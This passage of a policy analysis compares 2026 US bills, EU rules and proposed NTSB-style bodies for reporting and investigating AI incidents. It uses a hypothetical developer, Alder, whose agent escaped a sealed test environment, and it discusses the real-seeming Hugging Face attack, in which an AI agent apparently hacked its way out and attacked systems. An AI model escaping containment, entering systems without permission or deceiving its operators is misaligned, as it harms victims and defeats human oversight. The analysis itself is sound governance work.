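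What triggers a report also matters more than the deadline. OpenAI announced its part in the attack one day after discovering it, which would have met any of the deadlines in the table. If the unauthorized internet access that staff found around 26 May had also triggered a reporting duty, a 72-hour deadline would have expired nearly six weeks before the core of the attack began.

Arnold and Llerena say that state reports also need little more than the date and a brief summary, so Alder's two-page reply would probably be long enough. They recommend a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

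The EU has much stronger powers to check what a company reports. But the Commission can also fine the company for breaking its safety duties, so the company's own frank report may help build a case against it. None of these laws has a general rule keeping reports out of later enforcement cases.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

| Bill | Incident reports | Power to investigate an incident | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
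|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Mandatory within 7 days | Subpoenas to check whether a developer obeyed the reporting law | $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Mandatory within 72 hours | No subpoena, but outside auditors get access | $1 million a day |
| Secure AI Development Act | Voluntary | None | None |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None | None, since it only sets standards | None |

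The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to penalizing only the failure to report. Developers of designated models would have to report attempts by a model to deceive its operators or enter systems without permission, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented harm. Neither the report nor anything a developer wrote solely to prepare it could be used as evidence against that developer in court.

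The maximum daily fine under Moran's bill is almost 2,900 times what the FTC can charge per day for a late answer in a 6(b) study. Failing to answer for ten days could cost a company $20 million, enough to make the company in the earlier disclosure example report its incident.

The subpoena power in Moran's bill is narrower than the NTSB's, but it could still produce a lot of evidence. Developers would have to report any causes and safeguard failures they knew about, so officials checking Alder's report could demand the alert of 4 March and the messages about it. However, Alder would have to report only what it knew, which would give it a reason to limit its own investigation.

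Alder could also dispute whether the duty applied at all, because the bill exempts some behaviour that developers deliberately elicit in tests. Alder wanted its agent to hack but not to leave the sealed environment, so it is unclear whether the exemption would apply.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require reports of a broader range of incidents than the state laws do. It covers stolen model weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. In its post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute interprets "loss of control" to include any escape from a test environment, but it wants Congress to define the term. Under that interpretation, Alder would have had to report the February escape.

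The post also criticizes the bill for giving the government no power to investigate what companies report. Large developers would have to give an outside auditor access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but the auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework. The audit would be a useful source of evidence but could not replace an incident investigation.

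FRONTIER also does less than Moran's bill to separate reports from enforcement. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. The reporting section doesn't stop them from using a report in another case against the developer, so the developer's lawyers would probably write the report with a court in mind.

The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Disobeying such an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would override state laws on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois.

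Neither House bill's reporting section requires a company to keep its activity logs. Under either bill, Alder could file its report on time and still let the log for 3 March expire on 2 April, unless it expected a lawsuit or another law required it to keep the log. China, by contrast, requires providers of deepfake services to preserve records as well as report illegal or harmful content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

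Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a public database of incidents. The director of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify the causes of each incident using voluntary reports. The section on incidents gives the director no power to demand more evidence, so the published causes might often be the company's own explanation.

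The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for using AI agents securely, including for tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but they could still help investigators by making reliable logs more common.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Officials would still need a way to find out which models are dangerous.

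None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. PYMNTS reported that Moran hoped a separate reporting bill would attract more bipartisan support than a broad AI law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up FRONTIER in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

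The attack on Hugging Face happened before the release of the model involved. The White House's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report such incidents, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Who would investigate

In *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*, Mitchell (2025) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended mandatory reporting in 2025, the year before the 2026 incidents. Someone also has to investigate what companies report. At an August event, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents" (LawAI (2026)).

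The following month in The Guardian, Arnold and Llerena outlined a federal investigative agency modelled on the NTSB, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The agency could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only after a clear trigger, limit each investigation to the incident and keep some information confidential. One agency would have priority so that companies wouldn't face several investigations at once.

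If a rule limited the investigation to the incident, Alder could use it to avoid questions about February. ExxonMobil fought the Chemical Safety Board for years over a similar point. A better rule would let investigators examine any earlier event that might explain the incident or show that the company had been warned.

The review bodies that Senator Markey's bill and the bipartisan bill from November would create could last longer than the Cyber Safety Review Board, because Congress would establish them by law. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, this matters more since June, when the Supreme Court ended legal protections against removing agency officials. A president could still replace a board's members, but abolishing the board would take an act of Congress.

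Congress could also investigate without passing a law, since its committees can already issue subpoenas and question executives in public. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Brennan Center for Justice), argues that the government must examine systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation. However, the majority party usually controls committee subpoenas, and committees have few staff who could reconstruct an attack from agents' logs. A congressional inquiry is therefore better suited to deciding what the law should be than to investigating one incident after another.

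Mehta, at the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also wants a government response to failures to contain AI agents. He moderated the August event, where the panel's topics included how to make companies comply with reporting rules and how to prevent abuse of those rules, according to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, disputes the usual reading of the Hugging Face attack, that AI went rogue. She argues that the lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Her argument is a good reason to be careful about rules based on OpenAI's account of its own models. It is a much weaker objection to an investigative body, which could check that account before Congress acted on it.

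### Protecting testimony without protecting wrongdoers

If nobody can use a company's report against it, a reckless company might confess to investigators and escape the consequences. Moran's bill limits this risk by leaving the company liable for anything that others can prove with independent evidence. For example, Birch could still use its own server records to sue Alder.

Victims who don't know about an attack, as two of Anthropic's victims didn't, are in a much worse position. Moran's bill would exempt the developer's report to the government from public records requests and wouldn't require the developer to tell the victim, so a victim might never learn that it had a claim. A law that protects reports should also require companies to notify those they harmed.

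Protected testimony can also undermine a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, immunity for what he told it about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court later overturned his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. To avoid this, prosecutors could secure their own evidence before investigators take protected statements, and investigators could hold the most sensitive interviews in private. The protection shouldn't cover lying or destroying evidence.

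A liability safe harbour goes further than a use restriction because it blocks a legal claim if a company meets certain conditions. FRONTIER would give similar protection to the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers. According to PolicyRisk, these assessors would be broadly immune from lawsuits over harms they assess, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations might take on the work, but broad immunity gives them less reason to be careful.

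A full safe harbour for developers would be harder to defend, because victims would have to pay for the developer's mistake. A narrower one could waive fines and punitive damages for a developer that reported promptly and completely, but still require it to compensate its victims. This would reward disclosure, as the EPA's Audit Policy does, but only where developers would otherwise face those penalties.

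Legal protection for companies does little to protect employees who want to contradict them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for AI developers' staff. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. FRONTIER would let anyone report an incident in confidence but has no whistleblower protections, although an earlier draft included them. Alder's test team could tell the government what happened in February, but they would have to trust that their employer wouldn't find out or that another law would protect them.

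### Independence from the companies

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a few AI companies. Warner's bill would put some of these people on an AI Risk Board, which would set standards for evaluating models. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and withdraw from decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers.

That might be enough for writing standards, but it would work poorly for investigating incidents, because an expert from a frontier developer would be judging either their own employer or one of its few direct competitors. The NTSB's party system is a better model because it keeps companies' engineers out of the analysis.

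FRONTIER would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would have Congress's watchdog report every year on the independence of the licensed assessors. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports might lose work. The government could instead collect a fee from developers and assign the auditors itself. Industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so even the existing proposal would meet resistance.

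Investigators also need some independence from politicians. The official who received FRONTIER's reports would have no fixed term or dedicated budget, and the Commerce Secretary could appoint that person without Senate confirmation. That official might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed a company with allies in the administration.

### Publishing findings without helping attackers

A detailed account of how an agent broke into a server could help criminals do the same. Security researchers often deal with this risk by telling the software's maker first and publishing later, commonly after about 90 days. Investigators could similarly publish the cause of an incident early and the technical details once companies have fixed the flaw.

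AI may make even this risky, because attackers can use it to find and exploit flaws faster. Warner's bill would have the Director of National Intelligence study whether this changes the case for disclosing flaws. Some findings would also stay dangerous longer than ordinary software flaws. If certain instructions make a model more likely to attack real systems, the developer may need to retrain the model and can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

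None of this justifies keeping the whole report secret. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face attack from the public facts. A report can say that staff dismissed an alert without including working attack code. Investigators could copy FRONTIER's sensible rule for companies' own safety publications, which lets a company redact sensitive material if it explains why, keeps the redacted information for five years and gives the government the full version.

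### Investigating a foreign developer

Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". The hardest part of such an investigation would depend on the other country's law, which may not let American officials question anyone there. Japan faces the same obstacle in enforcing its planned penalties in California.

A government has more influence over a foreign company that wants to sell in its market. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so officials have someone to ask. A country could also require companies to keep logs and answer investigators if they want to sell there. This would work much better for the EU than for a small country that a developer could leave without losing much, and it would not work at all on a company that never planned to sell in the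 country.

Governments could also share what they learn. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, American investigators could benefit from answers a company gave the Commission. But the company might tell the Commission less if it expected American prosecutors to read its answers, so the agreement should preserve any limits on how those answers can be used.

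Chinese companies must already report some incidents to their own government, but foreign investigators have no right to see those reports. Investigators may need less help from the developer if a Chinese model has open weights, which anyone can download. If a company in Ohio ran an agent on such a model and the agent attacked someone, the company would hold the logs, and American investigators could run the model themselves.
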